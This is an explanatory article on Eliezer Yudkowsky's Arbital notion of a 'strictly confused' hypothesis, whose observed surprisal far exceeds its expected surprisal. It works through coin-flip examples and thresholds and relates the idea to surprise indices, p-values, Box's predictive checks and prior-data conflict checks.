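# Strictly confused: Yudkowsky's test for a failing hypothesis

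## What it means for a hypothesis to be strictly confused

A hypothesis is strictly confused when the data turn out far less probable than the hypothesis itself implied they would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence, introduced the term in *Strictly confused*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and related subjects. In Bayesian reasoning, people hold beliefs as probabilities and use Bayes' rule to revise them in light of evidence. Because the rule only compares hypotheses with one another, it cannot show that the only hypothesis under consideration is a bad one. Yudkowsky offered strict confusion as a way to notice that a hypothesis is bad before anyone has a better one.

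### Why Bayes' rule needs a rival

A hypothesis here is a claim precise enough to give every possible outcome a probability. "This coin is fair" is a hypothesis in this sense, but "there is something odd about this coin" is too vague to assign these probabilities. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the exact data observed. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of one hypothesis divided by the likelihood of another. By Bayes' rule, the odds someone should hold after seeing the data are the odds they held beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

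In a dialogue on statistical practice, Yudkowsky illustrates Bayes' rule with a murder. Professor Plum starts out twice as likely as Miss Scarlet to be the killer, so the odds are 2 to 1. The victim turns out to have been poisoned. If Plum were the killer, there would be a 10% chance that he used poison; for Scarlet, the chance would be 60%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 6, and the new odds are 1 to 3. If these two are the only suspects, the probability of guilt is 1/4 for Plum and 3/4 for Scarlet.

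A good deal hangs on that "if". Suppose the butler did it. The calculation still divides the whole of the probability between Plum and Scarlet, and further evidence will only move it back and forth between them. With a single suspect the position is worse. Someone who gives one hypothesis H all of their belief gets

P(H | data) = P(data | H) × 1 / P(data | H) = 1

for any data that H does not rule out altogether. However badly H predicts, belief in it never falls. A careful reasoner would hold back some probability for "something else", but that phrase gives no particular outcome a probability, so it has no likelihood to put into the ratio.

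### Surprisal and expected surprisal

The definition is easiest to state in terms of surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, measured in bits. An outcome that is certain under the hypothesis has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Arbital's *Shift towards the hypothesis of least surprise*, which calls surprisal "Bayesian surprise", gives the example of a bay where 1/8 of the oysters with pearls are blue, and 1/4 of the empty ones are. Someone draws a blue oyster. The surprisal is 3 bits if the oyster holds a pearl and 2 bits if it is empty, so belief moves one bit towards "empty", which halves the odds of a pearl. If the proportions were 4% and 8%, the surprisals would be about 4.64 and 3.64 bits, and belief would still move by one bit. The same would be true if the proportions were one in a million and two in a million, although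 anyone who drew a blue oyster should then wonder whether either figure was right. Under Bayes' rule, the update depends only on the difference between the surprisals and not on their level, which is what the test for strict confusion uses.

A high surprisal means little by itself, however, because any long record is improbable in its exact detail. It needs something to stand against, and the hypothesis supplies this too. Since H gives every possible outcome a probability, anyone can work out the average surprisal that would result if H were true. This is the expected surprisal, also known as the entropy of H. Two flips of a coin are enough to show the calculation:

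| Result | Probability if the coin lands heads 90% of the time | Surprisal | Probability if the coin is fair | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 81% | 0.30 bits | 25% | 2 bits |
| HT | 9% | 3.47 bits | 25% | 2 bits |
| TH | 9% | 3.47 bits | 25% | 2 bits |
| TT | 1% | 6.64 bits | 25% | 2 bits |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.94 bits | | 2 bits |

Two tails give about seven times the expected surprisal on the 90% hypothesis, while any result gives exactly the expected surprisal on the fair-coin hypothesis.

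The definition can now go into symbols. H is strictly confused by the data when

−log₂ P(data | H) is far above Σ P(x | H) × (−log₂ P(x | H)),

where the sum runs over every outcome x that could have occurred. A hypothesis does not literally expect anything, of course; the word is shorthand for an average taken on the assumption that H is true. How far above counts as "far" depends on how widely the surprisal scatters around its average when H is true. Arbital gives only an illustration, and a generous one: someone expects to assign a likelihood of around 1% to whatever they see, and then sees something to which they had assigned 0.000001%. In bits, the expected figure is about 6.6 and the actual one about 26.6.

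The definition averages surprisals, which are logarithms, not the likelihoods themselves. For 100 flips of a 90%-heads coin, the average surprisal corresponds to a likelihood of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is Arbital's figure. Averaging the raw likelihoods gives about 2 × 10⁻⁹ (not a figure from Arbital), which is more than 100,000 times larger. A few very probable sequences with hardly any tails pull the raw average up, so the likelihood of the flips from a real 90%-heads coin would nearly always be far below it.

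### Three cases with a hundred flips

Arbital's main examples all involve 100 flips of a coin. The page gives likelihoods, and the table adds the conversion into bits.

| Hypothesis | Flips observed | Expected surprisal | Actual surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | All heads | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Fair coin | TTHHTTHH… | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 90% heads | Random-looking, about half heads | 46.9 bits | 173.7 bits |

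In the first case, the run of 100 heads, the likelihood is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin, which is enough to overcome anyone's initial doubts. A person who began by giving the idea one chance in a million would end up with odds of around 2⁸⁰ to 1 in its favour. The fair-coin hypothesis is almost certainly false, but it is not strictly confused. It gave 100 heads the same probability as any other sequence of 100 flips, so the surprisal is exactly what the hypothesis predicts.

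In the second case, the coin alternates between two tails and two heads for all hundred flips. The hypothesis "alternating pairs of tails and heads" would predict this perfectly and would be favored over the fair coin by the same likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, but somebody has to think of it. Until they do, nothing in the fair-coin hypothesis distinguishes this sequence from any other. Under that hypothesis, any eight flips have a probability of 2⁻⁸, and any hundred have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

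The third case is the opposite. Someone believes that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, flips it 100 times, and gets a random-looking sequence with about as many tails as heads. If the hypothesis were true, a typical sequence would have about 90 heads and 10 tails, and a likelihood of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The actual sequence has a likelihood of around 0.9⁵⁰ × 0.1⁵⁰, about 5 × 10⁻⁵³, which is lower by a factor of more than 10³⁸. This is because about 40 flips that should have been heads were tails, and each one cut the likelihood by a factor of nine, adding about 3.2 bits of surprisal.

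A fair-coin hypothesis would have given that sequence a likelihood of about 10⁻³⁰, far higher than the 90% hypothesis did. The example shows that someone who had never thought of a fair coin could still conclude that something was wrong by comparing 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 5 × 10⁻⁵³, both computed from the 90% hypothesis alone.

Arbital calls the fair coin's failure in the first case relative and the failure of the 90% hypothesis absolute. A hypothesis fails relatively when it predicts worse than a rival that was reasonably plausible to begin with, so nobody can see the failure until they think of the rival. The rival's plausibility matters because someone can make up a better-predicting claim for any sequence. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky points out that after 20 flips, "someone rigged this coin to produce exactly these 20 results" has a likelihood advantage of about a million to one over "this coin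 is fair". But it takes 20 bits to describe what the rigged coin is supposed to do, so the claim deserves a prior probability low enough to cancel the advantage. A two-headed coin takes very little to describe, so its better predictions defeat the fair-coin hypothesis.

Detecting an absolute failure requires only the hypothesis and the data. If the 90% hypothesis is strictly confused, it looks wrong, but this does not suggest a fair coin or anything else as the replacement. Yudkowsky treats strict confusion as a signal to start looking for an alternative while one still has no idea what it might be.

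### Where the term comes from

Arbital's *By Editor*, an index of the site's pages, lists "Strictly confused" and the dialogue on p-values under Yudkowsky. It lists the page on least surprise under Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, along with an FAQ about the proposal that scientists should report likelihoods instead of p-values. "Strictly confused" sits beneath a general introduction, Yudkowsky's *Bayesian reasoning* (2016), and probably dates from about the same time. He posted the introduction on 26 January of that year and revised it on 26 July.

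In a comment on the Arbital entry, a reader called Leon D proposed the name "unexpected surprise", on the grounds that "strictly confused" suggests logical incoherence. This objection seems right, since the claim that a coin lands heads 90% of the time is coherent even though it predicted these flips very badly. Leon D's phrase also describes the calculation, which compares the surprise that occurred with the average surprise under the hypothesis. However, "surprise" is also the name of a feeling, and the quantity in bits doesn't depend on what anyone feels. According to Arbital's page on least surprise, people feel surprised for reasons other than a failed prediction, and they are also very good at ignoring evidence that ought to surprise them.

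### Combining studies

The most practical use Yudkowsky proposes for the idea is in comparing scientific studies that disagree. In his dialogue, a character called the Bayesian tries to persuade a scientist that papers should publish their raw data and some likelihoods instead of p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, on a chosen measure, if the hypothesis is true.) The background is the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings did not hold up when other laboratories repeated the work.

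The Bayesian argues that likelihoods are easy to pool. If one experiment favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B by a ratio of 4 and a second, independent experiment favours it by 9, together they favour it by 36. The Bayesian also insists that different effect sizes are different hypotheses. If one experiment finds a significant effect of 0.4 and another finds a significant effect of 0.1 on the same scale, someone tallying significant results would count two successes, but the Bayesian counts a failure to replicate because no single effect size has yet accounted for both results.

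Strict confusion comes up in the fourth of the five advantages the Bayesian lists, though Yudkowsky does not use the term there. When studies took place under inconsistent conditions, or when nobody has considered the true hypothesis, the pooled data will show it in one of two ways: every hypothesis will have a likelihood close to zero, or the best available hypothesis will have a much lower likelihood than it should have had if it were true. The second sign is the one to rely on, because likelihoods close to zero are normal for any large body of data, as the fair coin's 2⁻¹⁰⁰ showed. They are a warning only when they are much lower than the hypothesis implied.

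The dialogue gives no worked case, but one can be built from an experiment it describes, in which people choose between a cookie with green sprinkles and one with red. Suppose that two laboratories test 100 people each, and that 90 people take green in the first but only 10 do in the second. Researchers are considering just two hypotheses, that 90% of people prefer green and that 10% do. The two hypotheses have identical likelihoods on the pooled data, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The ratio alone doesn't distinguish this from an ordinary case of not knowing which of two hypotheses is correct, but the surprisals do. Each hypothesis has an expected surprisal of about 94 bits over the 200 choices and an actual surprisal of about 347.

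When every hypothesis is strictly confused in this way, either some of the data are faulty or the right hypothesis is not on the list. In the cookie experiment, the second laboratory may have swapped its codes for red and green, or the two groups of people may have different tastes, which neither hypothesis allowed for. The surprisals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but examining each laboratory's results separately shows that the problem lies in some difference between the laboratories. Each hypothesis fits one laboratory's results exactly as well as it should and fails completely on the other's.

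The result depends on which hypotheses the researchers included. If they had added a third, that people choose at random, it would have beaten both of the others on the pooled data. Its surprisal would have been 200 bits, equal to its expected surprisal, so it would not have been strictly confused, even though neither laboratory's results were close to an even split.

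## How to run the test, and what it misses

The gap between 94 bits and 347 in the cookie experiment was wide enough to judge without a rule, but smaller gaps need one. Arbital gives a definition and examples but no threshold, so anyone applying the test must first work out how much the surprisal would vary if the hypothesis were true.

### The calculation

The procedure has four steps:

1. State the hypothesis H and decide what data to collect.
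2. From H alone, compute the expected surprisal and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results scatter around their average.
3. Collect the data and compute their surprisal.
4. Work out how often data that really did come from H would have a surprisal at least that high.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, each head adds 0.15 bits of surprisal and each tail adds 3.32. The average is 0.469 bits per flip, with a standard deviation of 0.951. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of flips, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A hundred flips therefore have an expected surprisal of 46.9 bits and a standard deviation of 9.5.

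The table applies the procedure to Arbital's random-looking sequence, assumed to have exactly 50 tails, and to a shorter record. Arbital doesn't give standard deviations or tail probabilities, but both follow from the definition by binomial arithmetic.

| | 100 flips, 50 tails | 20 flips, 15 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprisal | 46.9 bits | 9.4 bits |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 bits | 4.3 bits |
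| Observed surprisal | 173.7 bits | 50.6 bits |
| Excess, in standard deviations | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Chance of doing this badly if H is true | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

It would be a mistake to convert the number of standard deviations into a probability using a bell curve. For 13.3 standard deviations, the bell curve gives about 7 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is too small by a factor of nearly 10¹⁷, because a 90% coin produces large excesses of tails more often than the curve implies. The error does no harm here, but in a closer case it could make an ordinary result look alarming.

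The first step matters too, because the plan for collecting data affects the spread. Flipping the coin until the tenth tail appears gives the same expected surprisal of 46.9 bits, but a standard deviation of only 4.6 bits, because the number of tails is fixed. When observations depend on one another, the surprisal of each must be calculated given the ones before it. Plus' *Information is surprise* describes this for English text, where the surprise of a word can depend on one or more of the words before it.

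Many hypotheses are too complicated for a formula, but simulation can supply the fourth step instead. Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, did this for a model of doctors' skill, in which four unobserved abilities affect how five patients respond to treatment. They generated 1,000 artificial doctors from the model they were checking, resampled them 1,000 times to see how much a score of fit varied by chance, and flagged any data whose score fell outside the middle 95% of the resampled scores. The data under test were also artificial and came from a model known to be correct, so they could tell whether the method worked. The score went well outside the limits when they left the ability to plan treatment out of the model, but only slightly outside with the correct model, and only in the larger samples. Their main illustration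 used a different score, but the same procedure works for surprisal.

### Setting a threshold

Neither the ratio of the two surprisals nor the gap between them is a reliable guide without the spread. Two tails in two flips of the 90% coin have seven times the expected surprisal, yet a real 90% coin gives that result once in a hundred tries. The 50 tails in 100 flips have less than four times the expected surprisal but are practically impossible. An excess of 20 bits is more than four standard deviations after 20 flips, but only about a fifth of one after 10,000 flips, when the standard deviation is 95 bits.

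Even Arbital's opening illustration, in which someone expects a likelihood of around 1% and gets 0.000001%, is not by itself conclusive evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a machine prints "OK" 76% of the time and otherwise prints one of 24 million equally likely serial numbers. The expected surprisal is about 6.7 bits, close to Arbital's 6.6. Each serial number has a probability of 0.000001% and a surprisal of 26.6 bits, as in the illustration. But a serial number should come up 24% of the time, so seeing one should not lead anyone who believed the hypothesis to give it up. The standard deviation of the surprisal is 11 bits, so the excess of 20 bits is less than two standard deviations.

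People have long decided by convention how rare a result must be before it counts against H. Hampel (2011), in *Potential Surprises*, recalls that Jacob Bernoulli gave a probability of 999/1000 as an example of practical certainty, while Antoine Augustin Cournot, in the nineteenth century, wanted the remaining doubt to be infinitesimally small. By Bernoulli's standard, 100 flips would strictly confuse the 90% hypothesis if at least 21 were tails, which means a surprisal of 81.8 bits or more. At that threshold, the test will also reject about one in a thousand true hypotheses, so someone who checks many hypotheses should set it higher.

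### Weaver's index and Good's

The idea of comparing a probability with its own average is much older than Arbital. In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a "surprise index" to separate events that are surprising from events that are merely rare. Cook, in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the definition:

surprise index = Σ p² / p(observed)

The numerator is the average probability, because an outcome with probability p turns up with frequency p. When all the outcomes are equally likely, the index is 1 however many there are, so no sequence from a fair coin is surprising. In Cook's other example, the number of legs a person has, the index is about 1 for two legs and very large for any other number.

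So far this agrees with strict confusion. But Weaver's index becomes misleading for long records with unequal probabilities, because its numerator is a raw average that a few very probable sequences inflate. For 100 flips of the 90% coin, the numerator is 0.82¹⁰⁰, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a typical sequence with ten tails has an index of about 316,000. A real 90% coin would produce an index above 1 in nearly 98% of such experiments, so 1 is useless as a threshold for ordinary results.

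I. J. Good, a statistician who generalized Weaver's index in 1956, also considered a version that avoids this problem. As Ghosh and Cooper (2023), in *On Surprise Indices Related to Univariate Discrete and Continuous Distributions*, describe it, the numerator becomes the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the ordinary average. (The formula they print averages the logarithm of the outcome, where the definition calls for the logarithm of its probability.) A geometric mean is what one gets by averaging logarithms and converting back, so the base-2 logarithm of this index is

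observed surprisal − expected surprisal,

which is precisely the excess that the test for strict confusion measures. The sequence with ten tails now has an index of 1, and the one with 50 tails has an index of about 10³⁸. Hampel had independently arrived at a definition of surprise that differed only by an additive constant from the version Good thought most important. That is what one would expect if one of them subtracted the average and the other did not.

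Logarithms are the right thing to average because the probabilities of independent observations multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent terms, unlike the product, usually lands close to its average, relative to its size. Nelson (2016), in *Reduced perplexity*, similarly points out that when scoring forecasters, the average logarithmic score and the geometric mean of the probabilities measure the same thing.

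Neither index comes with a probability. In *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis*, Howard (2009) proposes a modified p-value for rejecting a model when the outcome is surprising relative to the other possible outcomes. This is similar in spirit to the fourth step above. Howard says the modified p-value relates to Weaver's and Good's indices as a p-value relates to odds and log-odds.

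### When a false hypothesis fails the test

A hypothesis can be false without ever becoming strictly confused. Blopig's *Modeling as surprise* (2022) explains that someone who uses the wrong probabilities will have a higher surprisal, on average, than someone who uses the right ones. The difference is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. But this compares H with the truth, and the test compares H with its own expected surprisal. The test therefore fires on average only when

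entropy of the true process + divergence of the true process from H > entropy of H.

The left side is the average surprisal that H will actually incur. If the coin supposedly lands heads 90% of the time, the right side is 0.47 bits per flip, and the left side depends on how the coin really behaves:

| True share of tails | Entropy of the true process | Divergence from H | Average surprisal under H |
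|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 15% | 0.61 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.74 bits | 1.74 bits |

The test detects that H is wrong when the world is less predictable than H implies. If H gives tails a 10% chance, it is off by five percentage points whether the true rate is 5% or 15%. At 15%, the surprisal is higher than H predicts, and the test will eventually fire. At 5%, the surprisal is lower, and collecting more flips only makes an alarm less likely.

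The test can also take a long time to expose a failing hypothesis. If the true share of tails is 15%, the typical excess after 100 flips is 1.7 standard deviations, which is weak evidence, and it takes about 400 flips to reach 3.3.

### Errors that leave no trace

In the extreme case, a hypothesis gives every outcome the same probability, as the fair coin does. Every outcome is then equally surprising, so the standard deviation of the surprisal is zero and no data can push the surprisal above its expected value. A person can therefore make a belief immune to the test by spreading probability evenly over everything that might happen.

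The test can miss failures of other hypotheses too. Suppose the 90% coin gives 90 heads in a row and then 10 tails in a row. The surprisal is 46.9 bits, exactly as expected, because it depends on the number of tails and not their order. But anyone watching would suspect that something happened to the coin after the ninetieth flip.

Suppose the same coin gives 100 heads. The surprisal is only 15.2 bits, far less than expected. All heads is the most probable sequence under the hypothesis, so every other sequence has more surprisal. But its probability is only 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, so a true 90% coin would produce surprisal this low less than once in 30,000 experiments. This result should cast doubt on the hypothesis, but by definition it cannot strictly confuse the hypothesis.

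A two-sided test handles the all-heads case by also treating far too little surprisal as a warning. Williamson and colleagues set their limits this way, with 2.5% of simulated results beyond each end, although misfit was their main concern. With the same limits, the test would flag 100 flips of the 90% coin if there were 17 or more tails, or 4 or fewer. Machine learning researchers use a version called a typicality test to detect inputs unlike a model's training data. They need both sides because an unfamiliar input can receive a higher likelihood than a familiar one. Too little surprisal is a different fault from too much, however, because the person who believed in the 90% coin was underconfident about heads rather than overconfident.

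A two-sided test still can't detect the 90 heads followed by 10 tails, because the sequence's surprisal is exactly average. Another test can detect it by checking whether the data can be described in fewer bits than their surprisal. Suppose the tester chooses a code for simple patterns before the experiment, with 10 bits to name the kind of pattern and 7 to say where the heads stop and the tails begin. The sequence then takes 17 bits to describe, about 30 fewer than its surprisal. Such a code acts like a rival hypothesis that gives a probability of 2⁻ᴸ to any data it can describe in L bits. If H is true, the chance that the rival beats H by k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which for 30 bits is about one in a billion.

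The same reasoning can reject the fair coin, which neither version of the surprisal test can do. If "repeat TTHH 25 times" takes 30 bits to write down, it saves 70 of the 100 bits that the fair coin implies, and the chance of saving that much with a fair coin is below 10⁻²¹. For the 100 heads from the 90% coin, the 17-bit code saves nothing, because the surprisal was only 15.2 bits. A shorter code for "all heads" would save something, but the two-sided test detects this case more easily.

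Mathematicians call the amount saved by the shortest possible description the data's randomness deficiency. No program can find the shortest description in every case, so in practice people use compression software, which finds the kinds of pattern its designers provided for. Such software can still pick out a repeating sequence that no human had thought to look for, but it does so by introducing many rival hypotheses, which strict confusion was meant to do without.

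### Measurements on a continuous scale

Everything so far has assumed separate outcomes, each with its own probability. But a length or a waiting time can take any value in a range, and the probability of any exact value is zero. Hypotheses about such quantities give a probability density instead, meaning a probability per metre or per year, and people often use the density in the surprisal formula in place of a probability.

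Changing the units of measurement does not affect the test's result. Under the hypothesis that light bulbs last a year on average and are equally likely to fail at any moment, however long they have already lasted, the expected surprisal is 1.44 bits when time is measured in years. Switching to days divides every density by 365, which adds 8.5 bits to both the expected and the observed surprisal, so the excess stays the same. Ghosh and Cooper conjecture that rescaling leaves the surprise index unchanged. For Good's version of the index, this follows directly because the conversion factor cancels.

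Changing to a logarithmic scale, however, can reverse the test's verdict, because it stretches some parts of the range more than others. Suppose a bulb fails after 53 minutes, a ten-thousandth of a year. In years, its surprisal is almost zero, about the best score any bulb could have, because the density is highest at the start. If the same hypothesis is stated for the logarithm of the burning time, the surprisal is 13.3 bits against an expected 2.3, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the hypothesis were true, about one bulb in 9,000 would score that badly.

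One remedy is to sort the measurements into bins and give each bin a probability. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), which develops measures of surprise for events on the road, does this with forecasts of future position before computing surprisal. But the verdict then depends on the choice of bins. Narrow bins of equal width in years reproduce the first verdict on the bulb, and narrow bins that each cover the same ratio of times reproduce the second. If someone draws the bins so that each has the same probability under H, the hypothesis is uniform over them and no measurement can leave it strictly confused.

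Statisticians have met the same difficulty in estimating unknown quantities, where the range of most probable values changes when they switch to a different scale. Stern and Pereira, in *Bayesian Epistemic Values*, quote George Box and George Tiao, who accepted this. Stern and Pereira avoid it by dividing the probability density by a reference density that represents little or no information. Since a change of scale affects both densities equally, their ratio stays the same. The method would also work for data, but anyone using it would have to justify the reference density, which plays much the same part as a rival hypothesis.

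## Whether the test is Bayesian, and how statisticians check models

Yudkowsky's test counts improbable data against a hypothesis without comparing it to a rival, which sounds much like an ordinary significance test based on a p-value. Yudkowsky rejects the comparison. He spends much of the Arbital entry arguing against p-values, and he offers strict confusion as a way for a Bayesian to admit that something is wrong without using them.

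### The case against p-values

Yudkowsky complains that a significance test replaces the data with a group of results that somebody has chosen. Suppose a coin that people believe to be fair gives a sequence beginning THHTTTHTT. A bystander calls this very surprising because the first four flips form a palindrome and so do the next five, which happens with a fair coin only once in 16 times. The arithmetic is right, but the bystander noticed the pattern after seeing the flips. It would deserve attention only if the bystander had written down that prediction beforehand, without writing down many others. Significance tests avoid this absurdity by fixing a few groupings in advance, such as the number of heads. Yudkowsky objects that this still leaves room for subjective choice, especially in universities, where researchers have strong incentives to produce significant results.

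His other example concerns stopping rules. A researcher flips a coin and gets HHHHHT. If the plan was to flip until the first tail, the p-value is the chance that a fair coin takes six flips or more, which is 1/32, or about 3%. If the plan was to flip six times, it is the chance of one tail or none, which is 7/64, or about 11%. At the usual 5% threshold, the result is significant only under the first plan. The likelihood ratio between any two values of q, the coin's probability of landing heads, is the same under both plans, because the probability of HHHHHT is q⁵(1 − q) either way.

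Yudkowsky would instead compare the fair coin with a coin of unknown bias, treating every bias q from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. He makes two numerical slips, though neither damages his argument. Averaging q⁵(1 − q) over all biases gives 1/42, but he prints 1/30, which is the figure for HHHHT, and a reader's comment asks where it came from. The correct likelihood ratio is about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the unknown bias, not 2 to 1. In his example of 13 heads in 15 flips, his ratio of 19.5 to 1 is right, but a fair coin gives between 3 and 12 heads 99.3% of the time, not 98.6%.

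### The same objections applied to strict confusion

Leon D, the reader who suggested a different name for the test, raised two objections to this part of the entry. The first is that it misdescribes significance tests. A tester chooses a measure of how surprising the data are, then checks whether it came out higher than the hypothesis implies. Leon D grants that this is even more arbitrary than choosing groupings. But statisticians try to pick a sufficient measure, one that keeps all the information in the data about which candidate hypothesis is true. For coins with different biases, the number of heads is sufficient, but the presence of palindromes is not. Leon D thinks surprisal is sufficient too. That is true if surprisal is calculated for the 90% coin, because it reveals the number of tails, but not if it is calculated for the fair coin, because every sequence then has the same surprisal.

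The second objection is more serious. Expected surprisal is an average over everything that could have happened, so the test uses the probabilities of data that nobody observed. Yudkowsky criticizes p-values for doing the same thing. Leon D calls the concept "extra-Bayesian" and sees no harm in that, as long as its supporters admit it.

Yudkowsky's own example is a good one to try this on. The surprisals below follow from the definition, but they do not appear in the entry or the comments.

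| Plan | Surprisal of HHHHHT | Expected surprisal | Chance of at least this much surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip six times | 6 bits | 6 bits | 1 |
| Flip until the first tail | 6 bits | 2 bits | 1/32 |

Under the second plan, stopping after k flips has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so the surprisal in bits equals the number of flips, which averages two. The chance of a result at least this surprising is then 1/32, the same figure for which Yudkowsky criticized the significance tester. By Bernoulli's standard of one in a thousand, the fair-coin hypothesis would be strictly confused only if at least ten heads came before the first tail. If the plan was to flip a fixed number of times, no run of heads could strictly confuse it. So Leon D is right, and strict confusion depends on the stopping rule, as a p-value does.

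Whether data confuse a hypothesis also depends on how people describe the data. A sequence of 100 heads does not confuse the fair-coin hypothesis, because its surprisal is 100 bits and the expected surprisal is also 100 bits. If someone records only the number of heads, the surprisal is still 100 bits, since just one sequence has 100 heads, but the expected surprisal drops to about 4.4 bits. The result now strongly confuses the hypothesis. The count also confuses the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, with a surprisal of 15.2 bits against an expected 3.6. No test for excess surprisal could detect that failure from the sequence.

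Counting heads is sensible, but it is one way to group the outcomes among others. The bystander could just as well record only whether the flips began with the two palindromes, and would get 4 bits of surprisal against an expected 0.34. Likelihood ratios are safer here. Six sequences of six flips contain exactly one tail, so describing HHHHHT as "one tail" multiplies its probability by six for every coin, and the six cancels in the ratio.

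Leon D also points out a link with confidence intervals, the ranges of estimates that frequentist statisticians report. Discarding every bias that the data strictly confuse leaves such an interval. It would be a poor one if the test used whole sequences, because after 100 heads it would still include every bias from 50% upwards.

### Box's predictive check

In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), the statistician George Box openly combined Bayesian and frequentist methods, arguing that science needs two kinds of inference. The first is estimation, which assumes a model and works out its unknown quantities, and for this he considered Bayes' rule the right tool. The second is criticism, or checking whether the model is any good, which he thought unavoidably required frequentist reasoning about data that might have occurred.

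Write A for all the assumptions of a model, including the prior distribution, which gives the probabilities of its unknown parameter θ before any data. Averaging over θ gives the prior predictive distribution, the model's probabilities for the data themselves:

p(y | A) = ∫ p(y | θ, A) p(θ | A) dθ

Once the data are in, Box computes

Pr{ p(y | A) ≤ p(observed y | A) },

which is the chance, if A is true, of data no more probable than those observed. Low probability is high surprisal, so this is also the chance of at least as much surprisal as the data produced. It is the same number as in the last step of the test for strict confusion, and Box had published the idea in 1980.

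In Box's example, someone is about to run ten trials and believes the success rate is around 20%, with about as much confidence as 20 earlier trials would justify. The expected surprisal, which he doesn't calculate, is 2.53 bits.

| Successes in ten trials | Surprisal | Box's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.55 bits | 0.42 (0.49 when recalculated from his prior) |
| 8 | 9.80 bits | 0.0013 |

Three successes are almost exactly as surprising as the model implies, but eight are a reason to doubt it. Bayes' rule would still turn the eight successes into an estimate of 40%, a third of the way from the 20% that the person believed to the 80% that they saw. Nothing in that calculation would show that the two were incompatible. If the person had been certain of 20%, the data would not have moved the estimate, and Box's check would have become the standard significance test for a proportion. Box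 considered this the most satisfactory justification for that test.

Some Bayesians reply that one can always criticize a model by listing the alternatives and computing their probabilities. Box gives the example of three models whose probabilities, given the data, are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. Suppose a fourth model, which nobody has thought of, is a thousand times more probable than the other three together. If it had been on the list, the third model's probability would have been about 0.001. Examining how the data departed from the third model's predictions might have shown that it was unacceptable, and might also have suggested the fourth.

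This gives Box an answer to the charge of using unobserved data. Under the likelihood principle, all the information the data provide about θ is in the likelihoods of what actually occurred. Box accepts the principle for estimation, which assumes that the model is true, but denies that it applies when the model itself is in doubt. Yudkowsky could give the same answer, but only if he stops treating reliance on unobserved data as a fault peculiar to p-values.

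### Whether the prior or the data model failed

Eight successes in ten trials discredit Box's combined assumptions without showing which one is wrong. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) distinguish two ways a Bayesian model can fail. The data may be surprising for every value of θ, which means the data model is wrong (perhaps the trials aren't independent). Or some values of θ may fit the data well even though the prior gave them almost no probability. Evans and Moshonov call this second case prior-data conflict. Collecting more data eventually makes a bad prior unimportant but doesn't fix a bad data model.

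They recommend checking the data model first and, if it passes, applying Box's calculation to a sufficient summary of the data, with everything superfluous removed. They prove that once this summary is known, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on the prior, so those details provide no information about it. For independent flips, the summary is the number of heads. This gives a principled reason to prefer the count to the sequence, at least when checking whether someone had the wrong idea of a coin's bias. In one of their examples, the prior favours success rates around 20% and ten trials produce nine successes. The check gives 0.000117, a clear conflict with the prior, whereas a single success gives 0.74.

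The result of the check still depends on the stopping rule. If the plan was to flip the coin six times, a uniform prior on the bias makes every number of heads equally probable, so Evans and Moshonov's check always returns 1. For HHHHHT, it returns 1/6 if the plan was to flip until the first tail, although the estimate of the bias is the same under both plans. They explain that a uniform prior makes less sense under the second plan, because it allows for coins that almost never land tails, and the experiment would never end with a coin that always landed heads.

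Researchers still use these checks. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) applies Evans and Moshonov's method to a particle physics problem. In *bayprior*, Penn (2026) presents software for justifying the priors in clinical trials. The US Food and Drug Administration, in draft guidance, asks companies to show that their conclusions still hold when the prior changes. The software approximates Box's probability with a bell curve and converts it into bits. In an invented cancer trial, two experts' pooled prior puts the response rate at about 36%, and 18 of 40 patients respond. Box's probability is 0.50, or 0.99 bits. Penn calls this figure a surprisal, but it is the surprisal of getting a result at least that extreme, not of the result itself, so it is not comparable with an expected surprisal.

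### Posterior predictive checks

Box's check can also reject a model because of a prior that hardly affects the results. Analysts often choose a very vague prior because they know that the data will soon outweigh it. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, therefore update the prior with the data first. They draw a value of θ from the updated distribution, simulate a new data set with it, and repeat this many times. Then they check where the real data fall among the simulated sets on a chosen measure.

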